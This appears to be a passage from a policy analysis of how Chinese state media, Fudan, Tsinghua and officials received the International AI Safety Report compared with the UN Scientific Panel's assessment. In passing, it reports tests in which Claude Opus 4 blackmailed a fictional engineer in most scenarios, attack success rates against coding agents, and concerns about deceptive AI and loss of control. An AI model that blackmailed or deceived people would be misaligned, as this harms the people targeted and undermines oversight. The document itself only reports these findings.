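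The next paragraph, however, presents Chinese open-weight models as a success and lists the companies that have narrowed the gap. Xu does not mention that the warning applies to these same models, so the risk seems to come from a type of technology, while China gets credit for the achievement. A careful reader can make the connection because the two paragraphs are adjacent.

Xinhua's Chinese round-up keeps the two subjects much further apart. Its section on industry describes open-source models as a technical "common language" (通用语) that more and more foreign companies are adopting because they are cheap and easy to deploy. The ARTEX attacks come later, under governance. The story does not mention that people who download an open model could remove its safeguards. It cites a UN Scientific Panel briefing that lists open-weight models as one way for countries to acquire AI capabilities. China's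 main news agency therefore gave domestic readers the case for open models, while the Report's case for caution appeared in an English-language newspaper.

### What readers of Chinese were told instead

Xinhua has covered AI safety, even though the Report is absent from Chinese-language coverage. It published a long article on China's AI trends on 28 January 2026, six days before the Report's second edition. 陳 (2026) summarised the article for a Taiwanese financial news site in *新華社解析中國AI最新趨勢*. According to the summary, Xinhua called safety a top priority and quoted two people who had worked on the Report. Zeng Yi said that AI health assistants must not mislead patients, and Ya-Qin Zhang warned of serious consequences if AI agents working together got out of control (失控).

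Zhang's warning is close to one of the Report's concerns. The summary identifies both men by their posts in China and does not mention their work with Bengio. The figures and studies it cites are also Chinese, many from ministries or from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. A journalist with sources like these could write about AI risk for a domestic audience without reading the Report.

State media mostly mention Bengio in his UN role. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) described him to English-speaking readers as a leading scientist and co-chair of the UN Scientific Panel, and reported his warnings about catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Chinese readers may see less of him. When the UN panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report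 on AI governance* (2026) quoted him on deceptive AI behaviour, but Xinhua's Chinese story on the same event does not name him.

Some Chinese-language coverage is for readers outside the mainland. *AI“越界”？* (2026), an October feature on international efforts to set up "guardrails" for AI, appeared in the overseas edition of People's Daily. It opens with the debates at the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

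Practical reasons could explain much of the lack of mainland coverage. The only Chinese-language news text found on the second edition is Bengio's press release in Hong Kong's am730. A mainland editor covering the edition would have had to convert the release from traditional to simplified characters or work from a long English document.

The contents of Xu's article make deliberate suppression seem less likely. The Report's remarks on China's safety framework and the country's share of the world's models are the kind of foreign recognition that Xinhua gathers for its Chinese readers, so an editor who had noticed them would have had good reason to translate them. More likely, few editors on the Chinese-language side had looked at the Report.

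## How have Chinese researchers and policy institutes used the Report?

Chinese institutes seldom cite the Report, and none of the publications we found attacks it. Three of them name it: a short note from Fudan University in Shanghai in February 2026, a longer Fudan report in July 2026, and a report that Zeng Yi, China's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, co-led for the World Internet Conference in November 2025. The two long reports mention it three times in all, once for a finding about what AI systems can do and twice as an example of scientists from different countries working together.

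The table lists these alongside other works where a citation would be natural. The count is a minimum because some works are marked "not checked".

| Institute and work | Mentions | Use of the Report |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan: Liu and Yuan, February 2026 | Subject of the note | News to follow |
| Fudan: trends report, July 2026 | Two | A landmark of scientific cooperation (2025 edition); figures on AI agents (2026 edition) |
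| World Internet Conference: report co-led by Zeng Yi, November 2025 | One | An example of international assessment |
| Tsinghua: Fu Ying's remarks in Paris, February 2025 | Closing remarks | Praise, without findings |
| Tsinghua: account of the CnAISDA launch, February 2025 | None | None |
| Tsinghua: research reports of the security and AI governance institutes | Not checked | Not checked |
| CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank: report on AI safety governance | Not checked | Not checked |
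| Concordia AI: newsletter and yearly survey | Not checked | Not checked |

### Fudan University

Liu and Yuan, two research assistants at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, reported on the 2026 edition in two paragraphs in English and put the full article on WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform. In the English text, they name Bengio, call the edition a follow-up to "the inaugural 2025 report" and ask whether the world has become safer in the past year, but they do not answer the question or evaluate the Report. They also describe the experts as coming "from over 30 countries and international organizations", which conflates the panel that governments nominated with the writers Bengio chose. The British government's Chinese summary and China Daily also conflated the two groups.

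Yuan then joined the 13 people who wrote the centre's report for a forum at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Yao Xu, the centre's secretary-general (not Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who advises Bengio), led the team. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), the English version of the team's overview of global AI governance, says that Western countries have "gradually de-emphasized AI safety". It cites as evidence that the Paris and New Delhi summits turned to development, innovation and investment, and that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes.

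Yao Xu's team writes in the Chinese version that scientists have kept up their efforts and cooperation although safety has fallen down the agenda, and calls the Report's publication in January 2025 the "landmark" (标志性进展) of this work. The team argues that making safety governance more scientific could serve as the "greatest common divisor" (最大公约数) between countries. Specialists are moving towards agreement on how to test models, classify risks and report incidents. Such tools could narrow governments' differences over risk, give regulators something practical to use, and offer a starting point for cooperation with "low political sensitivity" (低政治敏感性).

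The Fudan team's assessment of the Report is the warmest found from any Chinese institute, and it values the Report for its diplomatic use. It doesn't describe any of the 2025 edition's findings. It criticises Britain for renaming an institute but doesn't mention that the same institute houses part of the Report's secretariat. A reader who learned about the Report only from Fudan would think it was the work of scientists who carried on after Western governments had moved away, but a Western government commissioned it and still supports it.

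Twelve pages later, the Fudan team uses the 2026 edition as evidence. It says Bengio and his colleagues found that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can complete, 80 per cent of the time, software work that takes a human programmer about 30 minutes. The team adds that the "complexity" (复杂度) of the tasks agents can handle doubles every seven months. It also repeats the Report's warning that people find it harder to step in before a highly autonomous system does harm.

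The figures measure how long a task takes a person, which is not quite the same as its complexity, and they were out of date by July 2026. METR, an American organisation that measures AI agents in this way, had reported in January, in *Time Horizon 1.1*, that the length of task agents could complete was doubling every 89 days on the trend since 2024. Fudan's readers therefore got a slower picture of progress than the newer measurements gave, a weakness of any yearly review that others cite months later.

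The citation appears in a passage on possible "black swan" events, between discussions of whether AI could become conscious and whether it could deceive its makers. The team then extrapolates from the 30-minute tasks to an imagined system that has general intelligence, improves itself and can no longer be understood or stopped. The extrapolation is Fudan's own, since the team attributes only the figures and the warning about autonomy to the Report. The same chapter mentions Bengio twice more, both times as a voice of caution. It names him and Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic about current AI methods, as scientists who do not think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is necessarily the next stage, and lists Bengio among those who take a different view of claims about AI consciousness.

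The team gives the two editions different Chinese titles. The 2025 edition is 《国际人工智能安全报告》, the title on the British summary, and the 2026 edition is 《2026年国际AI安全报告》, with "AI" in Latin letters. The team doesn't mention that the two belong to one series, and it names Bengio only in the second mention. Different members of the team probably drafted the two passages. A search for the official Chinese title would find only one of the two mentions, which is a reason to treat low counts elsewhere with caution.

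The team could have cited the Report more often. The 2026 edition covers AI-assisted biological weapons, deepfakes and deceptive behaviour by AI, but the team uses other sources for all three. On biological weapons, it relies on three American organisations: the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On deepfakes, it takes statistics from the company Resemble AI. On deceptive behaviour, it uses an article in *Science* and a *Fortune* report on tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer in 84 per cent of scenarios.

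Distrust of Western sources can't explain this, since nearly all the substitutes are Western too. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, appears eight times in the Fudan report. It supplies comparisons between countries, such as counts of notable models and the best American model's 2.7 per cent lead over the best Chinese one in March 2026. Much of the Fudan report is about competition between countries and the gap between rich and poor ones, and the Index is more useful for that. The Report sets out what researchers know about risks, usually with qualifications, and it is harder to find a single striking number in it.

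### The World Internet Conference

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a conference report that Zeng co-led, mentions the Report once, in a chapter on major global risks, and cites it in one of its 123 footnotes. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write that the Report encourages scientists from different countries to "jointly assess the capabilities and potential risks of AGI and related frontier technologies".

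The sentence is part of a list of "forward-looking efforts" on dangers to international security, alongside the UN talks on autonomous weapons, a commission on military AI, the understanding between the Chinese and American leaders that people should keep control of nuclear weapons, and joint tests of AI systems. The paper thus treats the Report as an institution, a respectable attempt at international assessment, and takes no facts from it. Its facts about the speed of AI progress come from the Stanford Index, and those about the growth of deepfakes come from a company that sells identity checks.

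"AGI" is a mistake for "general-purpose AI", most likely because the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either. The error would be easy to make if the drafters translated their text from Chinese. The Fudan team avoids the ambiguity when it writes about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by using a longer term, 通用目的人工智能 ("general-*purpose* AI"). It is odd that the mistake survived, since the document's co-leader had sat on the Report's panel since 2024.

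The Report's absence from an earlier chapter is more surprising. That chapter surveys the world's efforts at AI governance in six pages. It lists four outcomes of the AI summits, from the Bletchley Declaration to the Paris statement, and two initiatives by scientists and campaigners: the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior researchers from China and the West, and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. The Report could have been listed in either group, because it is both a product of the summits and a work by scientists.

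The same chapter recommends the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, as a "blueprint" for assessing AI risk under uncertainty. The IPCC also inspired the Report, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). Someone arguing that AI needs such a body would normally mention the Report as the closest existing attempt, if only to explain why it falls short. Zeng and colleagues don't mention it when they propose that the UN's new scientific panel on AI should have the "guiding and coordinating role".

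The writers complain that "participation in international joint assessments of frontier risks is limited". This is probably about joint testing, because the next sentence says that only a few countries are exploring common standards and testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the Report does not test models. But the complaint comes directly after the list of forward-looking efforts, and the writers have just described the Report as a joint assessment, so they may also be criticising its 30-country panel. If so, the criticism is very mild.

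Even a single citation has some value as evidence, because the Cyberspace Administration organises the conference and the document uses official language throughout. One chapter title includes Xi's phrase "community with a shared future for humankind", and the document presents Chinese regulations as models for other countries. The ministry texts that omit the Report do not show whether officials would object to seeing it cited. This document cites it approvingly, so the Report was evidently an acceptable source in November 2025.

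### What Zeng Yi has said about it

Panel members undertook to promote the findings at home, but on the evidence found, Zeng has done little of this in public. The only comment on the Report under his name is the sentence in the conference report, which also carries the names of the rest of a 14-person writing group, any of whom may have drafted it. The sentence is in English, describes the Report in general terms and does not mention that he is on the panel. He spoke to CGTN in Paris and to Xinhua in January 2026 on closely related subjects, but the published versions of his remarks do not mention the Report.

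There is no known Chinese-language statement by Zeng about the Report, though he may well have made one. Scientists do much of their explaining in lectures and closed meetings, and Chinese institutes often publish on WeChat, where ordinary search engines find little. The Fudan centre, for example, published its full article on the 2026 edition on WeChat, and its website mentions no other copy. Xinhua and CGTN do not quote Zeng on the Report, but their editors may have left out what he said.

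But editors cannot explain the omission in the conference report, where Zeng had 39 pages and a leading role. He wanted governments to build an international system of early warning and scientific assessment, and he knew first-hand how an international group of experts writes such an assessment, argues over drafts and deals with dissent. The document uses none of that experience. One possible reason is Zeng's own preferences, since he had served on a UN advisory body on AI and the document argues for the UN. Another possible reason is the setting, since a conference under a Chinese regulator was a good place to promote a UN panel that Beijing supported but a poor one to praise a review that the British government had commissioned.

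### Tsinghua, CAICT and Concordia AI

Tsinghua has closer ties to the Report than Fudan does, through its professors Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, but no analysis of it by Tsinghua's institutes has been found. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy published remarks that its head, Fu Ying, made in Paris praising the Report. Fu also claimed that the Report had "received much attention in China". She was speaking less than two weeks after it came out, a period that included the Lunar New Year holiday, and the publications found from the following 18 months suggest modest attention. She may have meant the small circle of specialists she works with, which would make the claim easier to believe.

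CAICT may be the most important gap, because it advises the industry ministry and writes technical surveys that usually cite many sources. Two of its staff, Guo Sumin and Hu Naying, have at least an indirect link to the Report. The conference document names them among the people who belonged to the programme behind that document or supplied material and comments. That doesn't show that either has read the Report or that CAICT relies on it. A citation in CAICT's own work on safety governance would matter more than Fudan's, because CAICT's readers include the officials who draft standards.

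Concordia AI is a special case because Kwan Yee Ng, one of the Report's writers, works there. Bengio's talk at its Shanghai forum in July 2024 is the clearest known case of anyone presenting the Report's findings to an audience in mainland China, although Zeng was responsible for promoting them. Concordia AI's English-language newsletter explains Chinese policy to foreigners. It is useful for learning what Chinese institutes think about AI risk, but a favourable mention of the Report there would be weak evidence of Chinese opinion, because the organisation would be recommending its own colleague's work to readers abroad.

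### Objections, and how well they hold up

The Chinese writers discussed here do not criticise the Report, but several of their complaints about global AI governance could easily apply to it. A Chinese reviewer who wanted to criticise the Report would probably start with those complaints.

Yao Xu's team objects that countries of the global North wrote almost all the main rules for AI, and that poorer countries had to accept rules they had no part in writing. Its examples are the EU's AI Act, the American executive order, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Global Partnership on AI. The Report is not on this list and would not belong there, because it sets no rules and recommends no policies.

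Defenders of the Report often answer the charge by pointing to its international mandate. Greenberg, in *First International AI Safety Report Published Ahead of Summit*, repeated the British publicity that more than 30 countries, including China, had mandated the Report, but a mandate does not show that those countries endorse it. Mila overstated the governments' role by describing all 96 contributors as "nominated by" governments and international organisations. A Chinese critic who checked either claim would become more suspicious.

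Chinese scholars do not seem to mind that the British government published the Report. The conference report's footnote gives the British science ministry's publication number, "DSIT 2025/001", and a link to the British government's website, so Zeng and his co-writers knew the source when they cited it as international science.

**Western sources.** A reviewer could object that the Report draws mostly on research in English, much of it by American companies and universities, and so misses Chinese work. The 2026 edition covers Chinese safety rules and company commitments, but those are policy, not research. A count of the Report's references could settle whether it neglects Chinese laboratories, but no Chinese institute appears to have published one.

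Chinese institutes also rely on mostly American sources, which complicates the criticism. The Fudan report depends on Stanford, RAND, Goldman Sachs and the World Economic Forum, and the conference report on Stanford, RAND, Brookings and the IMF. Chinese specialists describing the risks of frontier models also cite tests of Claude and ChatGPT, because American companies and their evaluators have published the most on the subject. The literature is still unbalanced, but the imbalance lies mainly in what is available to cite.

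Loss of control is only one of the Report's subjects. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) describes it as also covering jobs, human autonomy, malfunctions and malicious use, and the agent figures that Fudan borrowed are about ordinary programming work. A Chinese official interested in economic growth might still find the Report gloomy, as reviewers outside China have, or think too much of it is about loss of control.

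Chinese specialists are poorly placed to call the Report alarmist, because they go further themselves. Zeng and colleagues warn of threats to human survival and want governments to be able to suspend dangerous research, halt the release of models and cut off funding in an emergency, a programme the Report does not offer. The Fudan team discusses whether AI might develop a will of its own.

The strongest objection is that the Report neglects developing countries. Two of the Fudan report's four parts are about cooperation between rich and poor countries, and the Fudan report describes inequalities that a review of frontier risks can easily overlook. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text. Yao Xu's team points out that an English word usually takes one token, while its equivalent in Thai, Swahili or Amharic may take several, or even more than ten. A business in Nairobi working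 in Swahili therefore pays more than a London business working in English to process the same text. Models also understand these languages less well, which matters when hospitals or courts use AI.

Zeng and colleagues make a political version of this argument, writing that 118 of the UN's 193 members took no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives and that most of those 118 were developing countries. The Report is somewhat more inclusive, since several developing countries have nominees on its panel. But the panel's 29 countries still leave out about 85 per cent of the UN's members, and few of the Report's writers work in developing countries.

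Bengio's team can reasonably defend the scope of the 2026 edition, which it narrowed partly to avoid repeating the work of the UN Scientific Panel. That panel is better suited to the subject because its 40 members come from all five of the UN's regional groups, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). A short report that covers a few dangers well may also be more useful to a ministry with a small staff than a longer one that covers everything.

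The 2026 edition dropped several subjects, including bias, which would have covered evidence on how badly models serve speakers of Swahili or Lao. The dangers it still covers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, also affect poor countries, and Zeng and colleagues argue that a gap in any one country's defences can endanger the rest. But a government mainly worried that its citizens can't afford AI, or can't use it in their own language, will find less about these problems in the 2026 edition than in the previous one.

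## Has the UN's AI assessment been received differently in China?

Chinese state media covered the UN Scientific Panel's first assessment of AI within hours of its launch on 1 July 2026, first in English and then in Chinese. The searches found only one state-media article, in English, about the Report's second edition, which had come out five months earlier. Scholars at Fudan and Tsinghua also gave the UN assessment more attention. Chinese ministries treated the two documents much more alike, and none of their published statements from the UN's Geneva meeting in July mentions the assessment.

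The Report is worth comparing with the UN panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) because Bengio had a part in both. He co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and both documents warn of deceptive AI systems and loss of control. Britain commissioned the Report, whereas the UN General Assembly created the panel, so if Chinese readers judge such documents by their sponsor, the two should have been received differently. But the documents also differ in many other ways, which makes it hard to attribute any difference in reception to the sponsor.

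| | The Report, second edition | UN assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 3 February 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| Launch | Press release from Bengio's office | Briefing by the UN Secretary-General |
| Next international meeting | New Delhi summit, the same month | Geneva dialogue, 6 and 7 July |
| First state-media story found | China Daily, in English, after 11 days | Xinhua, in English, after about three hours |
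| First Chinese-language state-media story found | None | Xinhua, after about 14 hours |
| Fudan's English text | Two paragraphs | A long article |
| Comment by Chinese officials | None found | None in the published summaries from Geneva |

### Two Xinhua stories and their copies

A United Nations press release announced the launch for 11 a.m. in New York, which is 11 p.m. in Beijing. Xinhua posted its English story at 1.45 a.m. and its Chinese story at 1 p.m.

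Both stories describe the assessment as a shared evidence base for the UN's member states (共享的证据基础 in Chinese). Xinhua printed the phrase without quotation marks, but it is the UN's own. The same words appear in UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, as does the hope that the evidence will help governments "navigate a rapidly changing technology". Xinhua's English story cites the panel's press release five times, so the reporter probably found the phrase there. Xinhua's use of the UN's description falls short of a Chinese verdict on the findings, though it looks like approval.

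The Chinese story is five paragraphs long and contains no figures from the assessment. It names only Guterres, leaving out Ressa as well as Bengio, so Bengio's absence probably has nothing to do with him. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks could have "catastrophic consequences" (灾难性后果), and explains that governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. The Report's January 2025 edition had made the same argument, calling it the "evidence dilemma". Mainland readers therefore got one of the Report's main ideas from China's largest news agency, attributed to the UN.

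In its Chinese headline, Xinhua reported that the assessment called for better AI governance as soon as possible. The panel's job is to record where scientists agree and disagree, and the headline's urgency is closer to that of Guterres, who told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). China Daily had been similarly loose in February, when it credited the Report with a call for international coordination.

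Sina, a commercial portal, copied the Chinese story eight minutes later, and Qianlong, a Beijing news site, copied it within the hour. Both kept Xinhua's headline and text and added no comment. More people will have seen the story as a result, but the copies reflect a single editorial decision.

Readers of Chinese in Singapore could learn more from an AI-translated article in the Business Times. It reported that attacks on widely used coding agents succeeded up to 84 per cent of the time, and that the panel warned the risk of losing control will grow as systems gain autonomy. It also cited the 2026 edition of the Report, along with a papal encyclical, as a sign of growing concern about AI. None of the mainland news stories on the UN assessment connects it to the Report.

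### What Chinese officials said in Geneva

The panel presented its assessment at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum open to all governments and to others with a stake in AI (United Nations, 2026). Industry minister Li Lecheng led China's delegation. China Electronics News, drawing on the ministry's social media account and state television, reported that he backed the UN as the "main channel" (主渠道) for governing AI and offered help to developing countries and cooperation on open source. The article does not mention the assessment.

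Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, could have mentioned the assessment more easily, because it covers his theme, "Bridging AI Divides", at length. The foreign ministry's summary, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), mentions the Global AI Governance Initiative and the coming conference in Shanghai but not the assessment. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides* (2026) follows it almost word for word. Both ministries published only summaries, so either man may have welcomed the assessment in a sentence that his staff did not think worth keeping.

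The industry ministry took an interest in the panel. According to China Electronics News, the panel's Chinese members used its sessions to "systematically" publicise (体系化宣介) China's AI achievements, governance experience and international contributions. This is odd praise for members of a body that the UN Innovation Network describes as having a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate", and it suggests that officials valued the panel partly as a platform for such publicity. China's nominee to the Report has no similar platform.

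One of the two members, Song Haitao, presented the part of the assessment on management, governance and reliability. According to Xinhua's Chinese round-up of the meeting, he told delegates that developing countries lacked the capacity to evaluate and audit AI, that China was helping them through the UN, and that open-source models suited their needs. The round-up also calls the assessment "an important reference" (重要参考) for the discussions, the warmest phrase found in the state coverage. Xinhua's English version, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), omits Song and this phrase, and mentions the assessment only in its last paragraph.

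The interest soon faded in some places. Ten days after the dialogue, *China's Vision Shines in Global AI Governance* (Wang and Cui, 2026) reported Li's message in Science and Technology Daily without mentioning the panel or its work.

Official support for the UN's role also predated the assessment. In April a Chinese envoy in Vienna called the UN the main channel for global AI governance (Xinhua, *China supports UN as main channel for global AI governance*, 2026). In May China's deputy representative in New York supported a "central role" for it (Xinhua, *Chinese envoy calls for promoting AI for greater good*, 2026). Li and Jia would presumably have said much the same in Geneva whatever the panel had found.

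People from both the UN panel and the Report took part in a side event on the first day, which Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance ran with a Swiss think tank. The participants listed in I-AIIG (2026) include Shen Jian, China's deputy representative in Geneva; Ressa and Song from the UN panel; and Stephen Clare from the Report. A Chinese diplomat was evidently willing to appear alongside people from the Report at a UN meeting. But the institute's account gives the UN assessment's main conclusion and mentions the Report only in Clare's job title, and it doesn't record what Clare or Shen said.

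### Fudan and Tsinghua on the UN assessment

The most detailed Chinese response found is an article that Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published on the day the dialogue opened. It goes through the assessment part by part, including the material on deceptive models and agents that escape human supervision. It begins its case for the panel with the 118 countries that Zeng and colleagues also cited, which it says took part in no "influential" process.

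That wording is looser than the original. The figure comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (Chinese title: *治理人工智能，助力造福人类*), the 2024 report of the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. The count covers seven initiatives, including the Bletchley Declaration, and excludes UN texts such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The statistic Fudan uses to explain why the world needed the UN panel therefore includes the Report's founding document among the arrangements that left most countries out. Zeng Yi sat on the advisory body, which also proposed the panel.

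The UN panel's membership is less universal than the contrast implies. Two of its 40 members are Chinese, so it represents at most 39 nationalities, compared with the 29 countries on the Report's own panel. The bigger difference is that the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, set up the UN panel.

Fudan writes proudly about the two Chinese members. Wang Jian founded Alibaba Cloud and directs the research laboratory ZJ Lab, and Song heads an AI institute in Shanghai. The article says their participation reflects China's "active engagement" in the UN's work and makes the assessment more representative of developing countries. It also notes that the panel credits Qwen and DeepSeek with helping to spread open-weight models, but does not mention that Qwen also belongs to Alibaba.

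The Fudan article does not mention Bengio or the Report, even where its argument seems to need the Report. It praises the panel for moving AI governance "from a competition of opinions to a consensus based on evidence", and says that the discussion had previously been scattered across company documents, national rules and academic papers. The Report had been bringing that literature together for two years, and Fudan's trends report of the same month called the Report's 2025 edition a landmark. The omission may be because different people wrote the two Fudan texts. Fudan may also have followed the UN's publicity, which presented the panel as the first body of its kind.

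The assessment's donors include the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation. The Fudan article's one remark on money is that rich countries still pay for much of the work meant to serve poorer ones. Fudan accepts this as a realistic basis for cooperation, provided that poorer countries get "shared ownership". Western funding alone, then, does not deter these scholars. Who owns the result may matter more, and the Report's Crown copyright puts it at a disadvantage there.

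Fudan's enthusiasm should carry somewhat less weight. Its centre began at the opening of the 2025 World AI Conference, according to the editor's note to Chen (2026), in *AI for good, co-creating the future*, and that conference's Action Plan endorsed the UN panel before the panel existed.

In *China's vision for global AI governance*, a commentary for CGTN, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua picks out a single finding, that the AI divide now concerns who can shape the technology as well as who can use it. The article then turns to China's own initiatives. Xiao writes that for many developing countries practical uses of AI are "often more immediate than debates over frontier model governance". A scholar with that view will find more to quote in the UN assessment, which covers farming and schools, than in the Report's 2026 edition.

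### How much does the sponsor explain?

A United Nations transcript shows that Guterres introduced the assessment himself, with Bengio and Ressa joining by video. News agencies routinely report a Secretary-General's activities, and Xinhua ran a separate story on his opening speech in Geneva, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The launch could explain nearly all of Xinhua's speed on 2 July, and why there was a Chinese story at all, even if officials had no preference for the UN over Britain.

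The Geneva summit, held days after the UN assessment came out, gave editors a second reason to cover it. The timing cannot fully explain the coverage, because the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report came out just before the Paris summit and was not mentioned in the state coverage found. But the UN panel also presented its work to delegates as part of the Geneva programme. The summit probably explains the later round-ups better than it explains the first stories.

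The UN assessment covers health, education, agriculture, jobs and culture as well as the dangers of advanced AI. This breadth could explain most of the scholars' interest, since Fudan, Xiao and Song all dwell on the gap between rich and poor countries. It explains less of the news coverage, because the Report's January 2025 edition was broader than its successor and no Chinese-language story about that edition turned up either, though the evidence for that period is thin.

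AI had advanced a great deal between January 2025 and July 2026, and Chinese leaders were paying more attention to its risks. This is a fair objection to comparing the UN assessment's reception with that of the 2025 International AI Safety Report. It hardly applies to the 2026 edition, which came out less than five months before the UN assessment and was met with similar silence in Chinese.

The launch and the summit are largely part of the sponsorship explanation, since both came with the UN's name. A Secretary-General would not have introduced a document commissioned by the British government, so sponsorship almost certainly matters as a source of publicity. It is harder to establish whether it also matters as a political signal, so that an editor in Beijing feels safer with a UN document than with a British one. China's "main channel" line makes this plausible, but the ministries' silence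 in Geneva is evidence against a strong version of it, because officials who cite documents according to sponsor had every reason to cite this one.

The panel plans to publish thematic briefs between its main assessments, as Bengio's team does with its Key Updates. Comparing Chinese reactions to a brief and a Key Update published in the same season, neither involving the Secretary-General or a summit, would be a better test of whether China receives the two bodies' work differently.
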